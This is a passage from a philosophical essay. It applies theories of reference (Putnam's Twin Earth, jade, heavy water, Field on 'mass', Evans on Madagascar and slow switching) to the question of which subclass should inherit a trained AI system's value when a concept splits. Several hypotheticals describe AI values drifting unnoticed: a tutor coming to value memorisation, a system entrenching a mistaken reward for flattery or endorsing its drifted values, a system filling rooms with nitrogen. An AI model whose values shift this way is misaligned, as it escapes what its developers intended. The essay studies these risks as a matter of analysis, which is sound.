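A person's typicality ratings also change over time. Barsalou found that the correlation between a person's earlier and later ratings was about 0.92 after an hour, 0.87 after a day, and around 0.80 after a week or more.

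The central-subclass rule depends on the order of the scores, which can often reverse even at these correlations. If the ratings follow a normal distribution and we pick two subclasses at random, the chance that two sets of ratings put them in opposite orders is arccos(r)/π. With a correlation of 0.50, two people will disagree about which subclass is more typical a third of the time. With 0.80, one person will reverse the order after a week about a fifth of the time. Reversals will be rarer for pairs as far apart in typicality as robins and penguins, and more common for pairs with similar scores. Under the exclusive version, each reversal that changes the top-ranked subclass would move the entire value to a different subclass.

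Typicality also depends on point of view. Barsalou reports that students and professors rate it differently, and that people are surprisingly good at predicting another group's ratings. Sentences can have a similar effect, since people who read about a bird swimming readily take it to be a duck. Someone could therefore have ducks in mind when forming a value beside a pond, and robins when forming one at home, without changing their concept of a bird.

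Barsalou concluded that concepts are "temporary constructs in working memory", which people assemble to suit the situation. If he is right, there is no permanent prototype to inherit a value. But his theory is hard to test because it fits almost any pattern of ratings. A more moderate view is that long-term memory holds fairly stable information about which features go together, and that each task draws on a different part of it. This view more easily explains the self-correlations of 0.80 and above.

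A defender could accept the moderate view and define centrality by the stable information, or by the average ratings of a large group. Either would make the rule more reliable. But if the value belongs to one person or system, the group's prototype may not be the one that person or system used, and the argument from what comes to mind no longer applies. How far trained networks have stable prototypes of their own is a separate, empirical question.

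### Do central senses last longer?

The history of words provides a different kind of evidence. In *Diachronic Prototype Semantics* (1997), a monograph that grew out of work he mentions in *Prospects and problems of prototype theory* (2016), the linguist Dirk Geeraerts developed the view that a word's central senses are more likely to persist, while its peripheral senses come and go. If this is right, the central-subclass rule would at least resemble what language communities do when meanings change.

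Computational studies have looked for a related pattern in large collections of text. They represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers derived from the words near it, and treat movement of the vector between periods as a change of meaning. *A bottom up approach to category mapping and meaning change* (Dubossarsky, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) grouped these vectors into clusters and found that a word's position in its cluster correlated with how likely its meaning was to change. *Verbs change more than nouns* (Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman, 2016) reported that words nearer the centre of a cluster changed less.

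The same three researchers later warned that measures of this kind are biased. In 2017 they repeated several such analyses on control texts, arranged so that no real change of meaning could show up. Some of the supposed regularities appeared anyway. The link between prototypicality and stability remained, but was much weaker than earlier work had claimed.

*Evolution of emotion semantics* (2021) found a similar link among English emotion words. Words that people judge more representative of emotion changed meaning more slowly over the past century, even after the researchers controlled for word frequency. Typicality was only one of several predictors.

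All three studies compare different words in the same field, such as "anger" and "awe", rather than following the central and peripheral senses of a single word, which would be closer to a concept split. They also measure tendencies, and central senses sometimes lose their place. Winters and Nathan point out in *How different is prototype change?* that an earlier central case can become peripheral or disappear as a related meaning takes over.

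English words have both narrowed and broadened in meaning. "Hound" once meant any dog and now usually means a hunting dog, which is hardly the most typical subclass. "Dog" seems to have begun as a name for one powerful kind and spread to the whole category. English speakers were changing labels, which gave no one a reason to care less about any kind of dog. People who had been fond of dogs under the old word could go on being fond of the same animals under the new one.

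## Does the value belong to the kind the concept was first applied to?

Typicality depends on how people picture a category. On a rival view, what a concept is about depends on the things people applied it to when they acquired it, whether or not they pictured those things correctly. When a system splits a concept, the subclass that the system's original samples came from would then inherit the value, even if another subclass now seems more typical.

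### Two planets and one word

The best-known argument for this view of reference comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who published a short version in *Meaning and Reference* (1973) and a full one in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He attacked the assumptions that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. If both were right, two people in the same psychological state would have to use a word for the same things.

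Putnam asks us to imagine Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth, where some people speak English. Instead of H₂O, its lakes and seas contain a liquid with a long, complicated formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. The liquid tastes like water and quenches thirst, and nobody can distinguish it from water at normal temperatures and pressures.

When a spaceship from Earth arrives on Twin Earth, the crew at first assume that "water" means the same on both planets. Then they discover that the liquid is XYZ, and report home that "water" means XYZ on Twin Earth. Visitors from Twin Earth would likewise report that "water" means H2O on Earth.

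Putnam then moves the story back to about 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. Oscar₁ lives on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth. They have the same beliefs about what each calls "water", and we may suppose that they are exact duplicates, down to their feelings and inner monologue. (People consist largely of water, so the duplication can't be quite exact, but Putnam makes the same point with aluminium and molybdenum pans.) Putnam claims that Oscar₁'s word was already true of H₂O but not XYZ, and Oscar₂'s of XYZ but not H₂O. He concludes that meanings "just ain't in the head", because the two men were in the same psychological state but their words had different extensions.

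Putnam argues that Oscar₁'s word excluded XYZ even before anyone could have told the difference. His reason is that people often explain a word by pointing to a sample. Someone points to a glass and says that this liquid is called water, and anything else counts as water if it is the same liquid as the one in the glass, a relation Putnam writes as same_L. People can rely on this relation long before scientists discover what it consists in, which may take centuries. An English speaker who called XYZ water in 1750 would have wrongly believed that it was the same liquid as the water in Lake Michigan.

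A speaker may point at the wrong liquid, so Putnam adds a safeguard. The speaker assumes that the liquid in the glass is the same as *most* of what the community has called water. If the glass contains gin, the speaker doesn't intend the definition to stand, and some fallback condition applies instead. The safeguard also means that if a little of the local "water" has a different structure from the rest, that small part isn't water.

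Putnam gives an example of such a specimen, a piece of metal that Archimedes would have called gold because he couldn't have distinguished it from gold with any of his tests, although we can with ours. Putnam holds that Archimedes would have been wrong and could have come to see it. The metal might, for example, have separated into two metals when melted. If Archimedes had seen it behave so differently from everything else he called gold, and then learned why, he would have agreed that it wasn't gold.

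### From words to values

To turn this into a rule for values, let *s* be the samples from which a system acquired a concept, and let ~ be the relation "is the same kind of thing as". If the system valued the concept's cases at *v*, then after a split:

value of *x* = *v* if *x* ~ *s*, and 0 otherwise.

The rule makes the large assumption that a value follows its concept's reference, though some values do seem to work this way. Putnam remarks that most people want a gold wedding ring to be made of gold, not just look like it. Few of them could test the ring, so they rely on others who can. Someone who discovers after thirty years that their ring is brass will probably still think they had wanted gold.

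The rule also lets a defender explain how a system might have rewarded the wrong things, which typicality could not do. If an agent had credited a few lumps of pyrite as gold, it could withdraw the credit for the same reason that Archimedes would have stopped calling them gold. The agent's own standard was whether something was the same kind of thing as most of its samples, and by that standard the old rewards were mistakes.

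This rule has an odd consequence for trained systems. Suppose that developers on Earth and Twin Earth each train a network to value water, and the two networks end up with identical weights. They would still value different liquids. Nobody could discover which liquid a network values by examining it, because that information is only in the training records. If someone swapped the two networks, each would pursue the wrong liquid until it learned both the chemistry and its own history.

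Twin Earth is an unusually easy case, though, because all of Oscar₁'s samples were H₂O and the rival liquid was on another planet. When a system splits a concept, the rival kinds have usually appeared together in its training data. Putnam says that if H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water, and the liquid on Twin Earth would have turned out to be "the XYZ kind".

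Putnam doesn't choose one kind over the others when the samples are mixed, which counts against the exclusive version of the central-subclass rule. Saul Kripke, who developed a similar theory at about the same time, didn't choose one either. According to Jacob McDowell's forthcoming article on Putnam, *Externalism without Essentialism*, Kripke thought that if about half of our original gold samples had been one substance and half another, we might have said that there were two kinds of gold, or else given up the term.

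### Jade

Putnam's real example of a mixed sample is jade. The word applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Jadeite contains sodium and aluminium, and nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron, but their textures are much the same. Putnam adds that the Chinese don't recognise a difference. Taken alone, these facts would make jade a simple case of two kinds sharing a name because the first samples included both.

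*Burmese Jade*, a gemmological study, reports that until at least the 13th century "jade" in China was generally nephrite, much of it from near Khotan. *From Baoshi to Fei Cui*, a history of the gem trade between Burma and Qing China, dates the rise of Burmese jadeite, known in Chinese as *fei cui*, to the eighteenth century, when changing taste at court made it more sought after than rubies and sapphires. Traders had a separate name for it and treated it as a type of *yu*, the Chinese word we translate as "jade". The French mineralogist Alexis Damour gave jadeite its scientific name in 1863.

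The original-sample rule therefore implies that nephrite should have inherited whatever value Chinese buyers attached to *yu*, and that *fei cui* should have counted as a fake. Instead, buyers accepted the new stone as *yu* and came to prize it highly. This is only weak evidence about which stone *ought* to inherit the value, since the court's taste may have changed. But it shows that people can extend a valued category to a stone with different chemistry without anyone feeling cheated.

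Philosophers disagree about how "jade" came to cover both nephrite and jadeite. Joseph LaPorte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004), treats "jade" as an everyday term with an open texture, which means that earlier use had left some possible cases undecided. On this view, jadeite was one of those cases, and speakers settled it by going on to use the word for both stones, not by discovering that jadeite was jade.

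Françoise Longy, in *Do we need two notions of natural kind to account for the history of "jade"?* (2018), thinks this is too simple. She argues that until the 1860s "jade" had all the features of a natural-kind term, a word for a real division in nature of the sort Putnam described, and that the usual accounts of how it came to cover two minerals are inconsistent. Her solution is to distinguish scientific kinds from common ones. Today, she holds, "jade" names a common kind. It has no single chemical structure, but it is more than an arbitrary grouping because knowing that something is jade still supports many inferences and explanations.

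If LaPorte's history is right, a system that valued jade had a value as undecided about jadeite as the old word was, and it has to choose whether to value jadeite because its samples don't settle the question. If Longy's is right, the system can recognise jade as a worthwhile category in its own right and keep valuing both minerals. Neither history implies that the value belongs to nephrite alone.

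Even a strict defender of original samples would have to decide whose samples to use. The English word "jade" descends from the Spanish name for a green stone, jadeite, that Spaniards found local people carving in the Americas in the sixteenth century. Lotus Gemology's *Broken Bangle* explains that the name "nephrite" also goes back to the American stone, which a Spanish doctor believed could treat kidney disease, and that Damour later gave the name to the Chinese stone because he thought the two were the same. So a system that learned "jade" from ancient Chinese carvings would end up valuing nephrite, while one that learned it from Aztec ornaments would end up valuing jadeite. Before the split, the two systems' owners would have had no reason to think they disagreed.

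The concept of jadeite has since split too. Gem laboratories now find that "jadeite" jade is a rock with three main mineral components, jadeite, omphacite and kosmochlor, in grains so fine that ordinary instruments can't easily determine the mixture. *From Fei Cui to Jadeite and Back* explains why Lotus Gemology stopped putting the three mineral names on its reports in July 2023 and went back to a broader concept, calling all three *fei cui*, as the Chinese trade already did. The cost of testing was one reason, so this doesn't prove that buyers care about all three equally. Still, nobody seems to have proposed that the most common mineral should keep the name and the other two lose it.

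### Heavy water

A piece of jade is normally either nephrite or jadeite, so someone could sort the original samples of jade into two piles, but this can't be done with water. Some hydrogen atoms have a neutron as well as a proton in the nucleus, which makes them about twice as heavy. Harold Urey and two colleagues identified this isotope, deuterium, in 1932. Water whose hydrogen is all deuterium is called heavy water, or D₂O. It looks like ordinary water, but it freezes at nearly 4°C and is toxic to animals that drink little else.

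There are about 150 deuterium atoms for every million hydrogen atoms in nature. If the deuterium atoms are distributed at random, about one water molecule in 3,300 contains one of them, and about one in 44 million contains two. An ordinary glass of water therefore holds nearly 200 quadrillion molecules of D₂O, or heavy water, but nobody before the 1930s had seen a whole glass of it.

LaPorte says that chemists decided, rather than discovered, that heavy water is a kind of water. He imagines a planet called Deuterium Earth, whose ocean consists of D₂O, and uses "dwater" as a name for D₂O when it is not counted as a kind of water. Earlier use of "water" was vague about such a liquid. Chemists made the word more precise by including it, but they could equally well have done so by excluding it.

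Massimi (2012), in *Dwatery ocean*, gives two replies. One is that "dwater" never had the scientific credibility of "heavy water". By the time anyone had isolated deuterium, chemists classified elements by atomic number (the number of protons), which is the same for deuterium and ordinary hydrogen. They had good reason to, because atomic weight is a poor guide to chemical behaviour and isotopes of different elements can have the same weight.

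Her other reply is about prediction. A useful kind term is projectible, which means that what we learn from some of its instances supports predictions about the rest. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that some terms lack this property. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but only "green" yields sensible predictions about the next one. Massimi argues that "dwater" is open to the same problem, because its samples don't determine how to extend it to new cases. Its users could avoid this by tying the word to D₂O content, but then they would rely on Putnam's assumption that microstructure fixes reference, which LaPorte set out to reject.

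This is a good defence of the chemists, but it less clearly supports appealing to the samples. Massimi's first reply rests on what chemists had come to believe about atomic number by the 1930s, which nobody could have learned from a sample of water in 1750. She also notes that Paul Needham, who classifies substances by their large-scale thermodynamic behaviour, would count D₂O as a separate substance. He had the same samples available but takes a different view of which similarities matter.

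For a system that valued water, the traces of D₂O in every glass are an old subclass, and a bottle of pure D₂O is a new one, like the carbon-14 diamond. If the system stopped valuing water with those traces in it, it would start filtering every glass. Whether it should value the bottle is a separate question. If it valued water because people drink it, there is a strong case that the bottle is worth nothing.

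### Mass

The two kinds occurred in different samples of jade and in different molecules of water. In an example from the philosopher Hartry Field, the two kinds can't be separated even in principle. His paper *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) is about what Isaac Newton's word "mass" referred to.

Newtonian physicists believed that an object's mass is its momentum divided by its velocity, and also that it is the same for every observer. According to relativity, no quantity has both properties. Rest mass, *m*₀, is the same for every observer, but it isn't momentum divided by velocity. Relativistic mass is momentum divided by velocity, but it depends on how fast the object is moving relative to the observer:

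*m* = *m*₀ / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *v* is the object's speed and *c* the speed of light. For an airliner, the two quantities differ by less than one part in a trillion. At 87% of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is twice the rest mass.

Every object that Newton weighed had both a rest mass and a relativistic mass, so his samples don't determine which one his word "mass" referred to. Field concluded that no fact does, and that "mass" *partially denoted* each. A sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" was therefore true when Newton believed it, and "mass is the same for every observer" was neither true nor false.

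Field was writing about truth, but his method extends to preferences. Suppose a system receives a point for every kilogram of mass it collects, and then learns relativity. It can still say that two kilograms at rest are better than one, because they have more rest mass and more relativistic mass. But it can't compare 1.5 kilograms at rest with a one-kilogram object moving at 87% of the speed of light, because the first has more rest mass (1.5 kilograms to 1) and the second has more relativistic mass (about 2 kilograms to 1.5).

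The result resembles the default version of the rule, in which some comparisons stay open, but here there is no central case either. More research into the system's training wouldn't help. Its trainers could choose a reading, as physicists have since mostly chosen to use "mass" for rest mass, but that would add something to the old goal.

### What was the sample a sample of?

Pointing is also ambiguous, even when the sample seems uniform. Someone who points at a diamond is pointing at carbon-12 (mostly), carbon, a crystal, a mineral and a solid, and the gesture doesn't show which of these they mean. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker could mean the stone *as* carbon or *as* a crystal.

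A speaker who intends to refer to "the underlying kind", whatever that turns out to be, will usually fail to single one out. Åsa Wikforss explains in *Are Natural Kind Terms Special?* that this is because every object belongs to indefinitely many kinds, including many natural ones. A more specific intention, such as to refer to whatever has "the same chemical composition", would do better, but people used natural kind terms long before anyone had the notion of chemical composition. And if the ordinary notion doesn't match anything that scientists recognise, the intention again fails to pick out a kind.

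Purity raises the same difficulty. Putnam later suggested that something could still be water with up to 20% impurities. Massimi recounts LaPorte's reply that the Great Salt Lake contains 28% impurities. A jellyfish, a tomato and an infant all have a lower percentage of impurities than the lake, but they aren't water.

Negative examples rule out categories that are too broad. If a system's trainers gave it no reward for graphite, which is also carbon, then "carbon" is too broad and the crystal structure must matter. To rule out categories that are too narrow, the system has to look at its positive examples. "Carbon-12" is too narrow because it leaves out about 1.1% of the atoms the system was rewarded for, all of which "carbon" includes.

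But this works only if the system treats every reward as correct, and Putnam's theory was attractive partly because it allows for mistakes. If the system can dismiss some of its old cases as mistakes, like gin or pyrite, it might dismiss carbon-13 too. It needs a limit on how many exceptions to allow. Suppose it adopts the narrowest kind of atom that covers at least a certain share of its samples. The table shows what it would then value, given the natural abundance of the isotopes. Protium is ordinary hydrogen, with no neutron.

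| Samples | Narrowest kind covering 95% | Covering 99% | Covering 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon in natural diamond | Carbon-12 | Carbon | Carbon |
| Hydrogen in natural water | Protium | Protium | Hydrogen |
| Natural gold | Gold-197 | Gold-197 | Gold-197 |

With a cutoff of 99%, the system values the element in one case and a single isotope in the other two, only because deuterium is rarer than carbon-13. Even the result for carbon could change, because the proportion of carbon-12 in natural sources varies from below 99% to above it. Whether a system valued carbon or only carbon-12 would depend on which side of 99% the diamonds it learned from fell.

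The problem remains even when the samples are uniform, as with gold. All natural gold is gold-197, so the samples fit "gold-197" and "gold" equally well, and no cutoff will select the element. The system picks the narrower one only because of the tie-break. If a laboratory makes some gold-198, which is radioactive and has medical uses, the system will classify it as not gold, although chemists say it is.

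Choosing the wrong level can also do damage. Wikforss lists air among the terms that have no single underlying structure. A system might learn to keep rooms full of air before it can distinguish one gas from another, then discover that air is about 78% nitrogen and 21% oxygen. If it decides that it had valued the main component of its samples, it will fill the rooms with nitrogen and suffocate everyone in them.

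### Can Putnam defend his own verdict?

Putnam had an answer to the qua problem, at least for liquids. He wrote that two liquids are the same if they agree in their *important* physical properties, and that importance depends on our interests. Normally the important properties concern what a thing is made of. But someone who wants a drink may properly call XYZ water. And if we found animals on Mars that looked just like tigers but had silicon-based chemistry, whether to call them tigers would depend on the context.

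This makes the theory more plausible and the rule for values much less useful. The rule was supposed to let a system work out what it valued from its samples. But the system can't group the samples until it knows which similarities are important, and for a value, that is nearly the same as knowing what it values.

McDowell argues that the appeal to interests also undermines Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth. As an externalist, Putnam thought the meaning of a word depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and community. But unlike Kripke, he came to reject essentialism, the view that a kind has an essence regardless of what anyone cares about. McDowell thinks Putnam can't hold on to externalism, reject essentialism and still insist that XYZ isn't water.

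McDowell's first argument starts from the claim that composition matters to us because it explains how things behave. Chemists can work out water's viscosity, specific heat, transparency and much else from its molecular structure. McDowell quotes the philosopher Erik Curiel, who holds that these links are so tight that quantum mechanics would have to be wrong if some other stuff had all the same properties. The discovery of XYZ would therefore be a disaster for chemistry. It would remove our reason for thinking that composition is important, and with it our reason for saying that XYZ isn't water. McDowell suspects that we wouldn't know whether to call XYZ water, and that there might be no fact of the matter.

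This argument requires XYZ to match water in every large-scale respect, but Putnam said only that the two are indistinguishable at normal temperatures and pressures. If XYZ boiled at a different temperature on a mountain, chemists could explain the difference by its composition, and they would still have their reason for separating the two liquids. Jadeite and nephrite are much like this. They look similar but give different test results, and existing chemistry can account for both.

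McDowell's other argument, that science has no single notion of "same substance", is harder to answer. Physicists who study flow classify fluids by quantities such as viscosity, so they treat liquid water and ice as different things, while chemists treat them as the same. At the level of quarks and electrons, it may not be possible to say what water is at all. Each classification is correct for its purpose, and Putnam can't say that one of them is *the* relation that the first users of "water" intended. Some of those users seem not to have intended sameness of composition at all. McDowell cites evidence from the historian G. E. R. Lloyd that Aristotle was content to apply the Greek word for water to a liquid that condensed from heated wine.

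A defender of the rule could side with Kripke and hold that nature has its own kinds, independent of our interests. McDowell finds no support for this in how scientists actually classify things. As he describes the position, two real kinds can overlap only if one is a subclass of the other, as carbon-12 is a subclass of carbon. A concept split always produces subclasses. So even if this realism is true and settles whether water and XYZ are the same kind, it doesn't yet settle whether pointing at a diamond selects the isotope or the element. The realist would have to add that some levels are more natural than others and that our terms are more likely to refer to kinds at those levels.

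Another objection is less damaging to the rule. *'Water' and 'Water'* (2025), a paper on the metaphysics of words, argues that Twin Earth supports externalism only if the two Oscars utter the same word, and that no plausible account of what makes two utterances the same word implies that they do. Shared meaning can't make it the same word, because Putnam says the two Oscars mean different things. Nor can shared sound, because Oscar still uses the same word when a cold changes his pronunciation. The rule for values doesn't need this premise, because it compares a system's concept with that system's own samples, whether or not someone on another planet has the same word.

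### When samples decide

The original samples can single out one subclass if someone has already determined which differences matter and nearly all the samples fall on one side. Gold samples with a little pyrite among them meet both conditions, at least for a jeweller. In such cases the rule excludes little of what the system used to value, because few or none of the samples belonged to the subclass that doesn't inherit the value.

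If two subclasses each supplied a substantial share of the samples, both have a claim to the value. In the friendship example, 55% of the training cases were friendships by text and 35% were in person. Nothing in Putnam or Kripke suggests that the subclass with 55% of the samples should inherit all of the value. Even if the difference matters, the natural conclusion is that there are two kinds of friendship, as there are two kinds of jade.

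Sometimes the samples have nothing important in common beneath the surface. Putnam mentions diseases that turned out to be only clusters of symptoms, and says that in such cases the superficial characteristics decide what belongs. No subclass inherits the value, which stays with the whole class, as it would under a refactoring. With "mass", by contrast, there is no old class to fall back on once the two readings differ, and the system must leave some comparisons undecided or ask someone.

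The rule is therefore most useful for things absent from the samples, as XYZ was. Suppose friendships with AI companions had appeared only after training. Every friendship in the samples would then have been between two people, which would give the system some reason to doubt that the new friendships have the same value. It would be only a reason for doubt, because every friendship in the samples would also have been between two carbon-based organisms born before a certain year, and the system can't learn from the samples which of these facts made the friendships worth having.

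## Can the inheriting subclass change when another cause becomes dominant?

Most systems keep encountering new cases after the original samples, and these may come mainly from a different subclass. A rule based only on the original samples ignores them. Gareth Evans, whose idea of causal dominance underlies the share score for centrality, thought that names can shift in a similar way. As people learn more under a name, it can come to refer to something other than what they first used it for.

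### Madagascar

Evans's best-known example is "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland, perhaps in a slightly different form. In *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973), he quotes a Victorian book on place names, according to which Marco Polo misunderstood a report from Malay or Arab sailors and so transferred the name to the island.

The real history is more complicated. Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, notes that the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias reached the island in about 1500 after wind blew him off course. His maps probably showed a large island labelled "Madagascar" off the east coast of Africa, but he and his crew called the one they had found Saint Lawrence. People applied the name on the maps to this island only later. Burgess (2014), in *Madagascar revisited*, puts the decisive shift in the sixteenth century, not the seventeenth. Both dates are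 well over a century after Polo's death.

The case is a problem for the causal theory of names, which philosophers drew from Kripke's work. On this theory, a name refers to whatever is at the start of a chain of uses, usually something that someone deliberately named. The chain holds as long as each new speaker intends to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Kripke's example of a broken chain is someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark.

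Nobody broke the "Madagascar" chain on purpose. Polo meant to use the name as the sailors did, and the mapmakers meant to use it as Polo did. The chain therefore leads back to the mainland, and the theory implies that a biologist who says "Madagascar has lemurs" is talking about part of mainland Africa.

### The dominant source

Evans agreed with Kripke that reference depends on causes, but he thought Kripke had chosen the wrong ones. According to *Evans*, a University of Washington course handout, the causal link that matters to Evans runs from the thing to the information people associate with its name. "Madagascar" names the island because the island is the dominant source of what people now believe about Madagascar.

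Information can be a poor match for its source. Evans thought it absurd that "Aristotle" could name some unknown person who has had no effect on us, merely because our beliefs about Aristotle happen to fit him. He compared this with sight, where you see the tree that caused your visual impression, not another tree that looks the same.

This makes dominance different from typicality, because a subclass can match a concept's prototype perfectly without having helped form the concept. For example, if a company designs a new AI companion to behave like an ideal friend, the companion's friendships may be highly typical from the first day, even though they played no part in forming the system's concept of friendship.

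Evans also thought that the same process gives a word its meaning and preserves it. This process operates all the time, so a word can lose its old reference whenever the old source stops dominating. In his example, someone accidentally swaps two babies just after their mothers have named them. Everybody knows one of them as Jack for the rest of his life, although the mother who chose that name gave it to the other baby.

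### More than a count

Evans explained dominance by varying the details of a story about Napoleon. Suppose an impostor replaced Napoleon when Napoleon was still an unknown officer, and the impostor then rose to power. Most of our information would come from the impostor, so we would say that Napoleon had once impersonated an obscure soldier. If the impostor had appeared only at the end of Napoleon's career, we would say that someone had impersonated Napoleon, and that Napoleon therefore didn't fight at Waterloo.

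The amount of information matters in this example, but Evans allowed a source that covers most of a person's life to outweigh one that gives a lot of detail about a small part of it. He also thought that dominance depends partly on why people are interested in the person.

His story about a young man nicknamed Turnip shows the difference this makes. Turnip leaves his village. Fifty years later a hermit settles nearby, and the few older villagers who remember Turnip wrongly decide that he has come back. Younger villagers pick up the name from them and use it for the hermit. Once the older villagers have died, "Turnip" may have become the hermit's name. But if the stories about the young man were rich enough, or mattered enough to the younger villagers, the young man may still be the dominant source. The younger villagers would then say, if they learned the facts, that the hermit wasn't Turnip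 after all.

Noonan, in *The Problem of Reference Change*, argues that this makes dominance depend entirely on how people would react to the facts. But a supporter of the description theory, on which a name refers to whatever best fits the descriptions people associate with it, can appeal to the same reactions. If people would judge that the name refers to the hermit, the description theorist can say that the descriptions true of the hermit carry the most weight. Noonan concludes that Evans hasn't shown that his theory differs from a description theory that allows causal descriptions, such as "the person these stories come from".

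For values, this raises the same problem as Putnam's appeal to interests. If dominance depends on what the system cares about, we can't tell from its records alone which subclass should inherit the value.

One could instead weigh information by how people acquired it. Chan (2022) applies Evans's theory to names for God and argues that information from direct experience can dominate the "dossier" attached to a name. Christians and Muslims might then refer to the same being despite their different conceptions. A similar rule would give a system's own dealings with friends more weight than the novels in its training data, but someone would still have to decide how much more.

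Yang (2017) points out in *On Causal Theories of Proper Names* that Evans's theory also inherits the qua problem. Carbon always supplies at least as much of the information as carbon-12 does, so counting sources does not show which of the two levels a system should use.

### Gödel and Schmidt

A theory that lets reference change also has to explain why it usually doesn't, including why the reference of "Madagascar" changed when that of "Gödel" wouldn't in a case Kripke imagined. In that case, Kurt Gödel stole the incompleteness theorems, his famous results in logic, from a man named Schmidt. Kripke thought that someone who had heard only that Gödel proved these theorems would still be referring to Gödel, even though Schmidt fits the description.

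Burgess answers by distinguishing *de re* attitudes, which concern a particular thing, from *de dicto* attitudes, which concern whatever fits a description. As Noonan presents the argument, later users of "Madagascar" were directly or indirectly acquainted with the island, so they had thoughts about it in particular. The person who has heard about Gödel has no such acquaintance with Schmidt and knows only that somebody proved the theorems.

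Noonan replies that acquaintance isn't essential. People can introduce a name by description, so they can also start using an old name for something else without having encountered it. He thinks "Gödel" keeps its referent because its users belong to a community and intend to conform to one another's usage. But Kripke's example works only without this background, since anyone who has it can also describe Gödel as "the man other people call Gödel".

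Other people can steady a system's values in the same way. If the system takes "friendship" to mean what its users mean by it, a run of odd cases won't easily change what it tries to promote. A system that relies only on its own records lacks this check.

### Replies that keep the causal chain

Kripke thought a causal picture could allow for the Madagascar case. In a discussion that Noonan quotes, he suggested that speakers can form a common habit of using a name for something new, and that this habit can override the older intention to use it as earlier speakers did. He admitted that this suggestion was vague.

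Michael Devitt developed a more detailed reply, usually called multiple grounding. In his view, the first naming isn't the only event that ties a name to a thing. People strengthen the tie when they use the name while perceiving the thing, and weaken it when they use the name while perceiving something else. If Dias had looked at the island and shouted "Madagascar!", he would have begun to weaken the name's tie to the mainland. After enough such uses, and a period in which the reference was indeterminate, the name would have come to refer to the island.

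Michaelson objects that this amounts to a voting scheme. Someone has to decide how much to discount old uses and how much extra weight to give uses based on perception. A steep discount makes names unstable. If the discount is mild, Dias's crew could have spent months on the island discussing its beaches and, strictly speaking, still have been saying false things about the mainland.

Michaelson's version of the causal theory, which he calls Futurism, avoids the vote. On this view, later events can help determine whether a mistaken use of a name is merely a mistake or the start of a new practice. Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" count as the first scat singing partly because other musicians later sang that way. Similarly, Dias could have named the island without intending to, if people later used the name for it. Michaelson prefers to say that such a speaker takes part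 in the old practice and the new one at once.

This would be a poor way to assign values, though it may be right about names. A system that has to act today can't wait to see which of its mistakes will become established. Worse, it can influence which ones do. If it mistakenly rewards flattery as friendship, it could turn the error into a new value by repeating it.

Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, denies that names ever change what they refer to. He thinks Polo tried to join an existing practice, failed, and unknowingly created a new name with the same spelling. He takes the two "Madagascars" to be as distinct as the "David" in "David Hume" and the "David" in another person's name.

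Applied to values, Sainsbury's view would mean that a system whose value has drifted to another subclass has lost one value and gained another. The new value might be a good one, but the system couldn't defend it as what it had valued all along. Similarly, if a thirteenth-century merchant had left money to the poor of "Madagascar", meaning the mainland region, and his executors still had some of it in 1700, the new use of the name would give them no reason to send it to the island.

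### Slow switching

A word can also come to refer to a different kind. Suppose someone travels from Earth to Twin Earth in their sleep and never finds out. On the first morning, the traveller's word "water" still refers to H₂O, so it is false of XYZ, the liquid in the local taps. But many philosophers would say that after the traveller has spent years drinking, washing in and talking about XYZ, the word has come to refer to XYZ. They call this slow switching, and Michaelson cites Tyler Burge's 1988 discussion of self-knowledge for the standard view that it takes quite some time.

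How long the change takes depends on how much weight each encounter gets. Suppose the traveller leaves Earth at thirty and encounters "water" at the same rate throughout life. If every encounter counts equally, XYZ becomes the dominant cause when the traveller is about sixty. If encounters lose half their weight each year, XYZ becomes dominant after about one year. In either case, the traveller notices nothing when the change happens.

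Something similar can happen to a trained system when its developers move it to a new setting. A tutoring system might learn to value "progress" in classrooms where students who got better marks had usually understood more. Its developers then move it to a website where people mostly get better marks by memorising past papers. At first, the system is mistaken whenever it counts memorisation as progress. If the dominant cause determines what the system values, after enough time on the website it is no longer mistaken, even though neither the system nor its developers decided to change what it values.

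### Correction and drift

Dominance handles early labelling errors better than a rule that privileges the earliest samples. Suppose a conservation system learns from photographs to protect otters. The first 20 photographs show mink that a volunteer mislabelled as otters, and the next 2,000 show otters. Under a strict first-sample rule the system would protect mink, while under dominance it would correctly protect otters. Putnam's safeguard, which uses most of the samples rather than one, would also give the right answer if it included the later photographs.

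Suppose the system then learns from a camera beside a mink farm, and software labels another 2,500 mink as otters. Mink now lead by 2,520 to 2,000, so dominance selects mink. Later samples corrected an early mistake in the first case, but here they added enough new mistakes to override a correct concept. Counting photographs doesn't distinguish these changes, so someone needs another reason to trust one set of labels more than the other.

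Evans's test of how people would react to the facts looks more promising, because the system's trainers would immediately say they meant otters. But the answer depends on who reacts, and when. The older villagers would deny that the hermit is Turnip, while their grandchildren might see nothing wrong with calling him that. If developers ask a system only after its values have drifted, whatever caused it to acquire the new value may also cause it to endorse that value.

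We do sometimes think that caring should follow the newer source. If parents learn after ten years that their baby was swapped, they will probably go on loving the child they have raised, and they would be right to. Their love grew out of their life with this child, so it doesn't rest only on a mistake about which baby was which. They may also want to find the other child, and that wish would not be irrational just because the child they raised is dominant in their lives.

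### When the leader changes

Suppose the friendship system from earlier continues learning after its 100 training cases, and each year it adds 4 cases in person, 6 by text and 30 with AI companions. It can't yet tell the three kinds apart, but an observer with access to its records can. After *t* years, the plain counts are:

in person: 35 + 4*t*; by text: 55 + 6*t*; with an AI companion: 10 + 30*t*.

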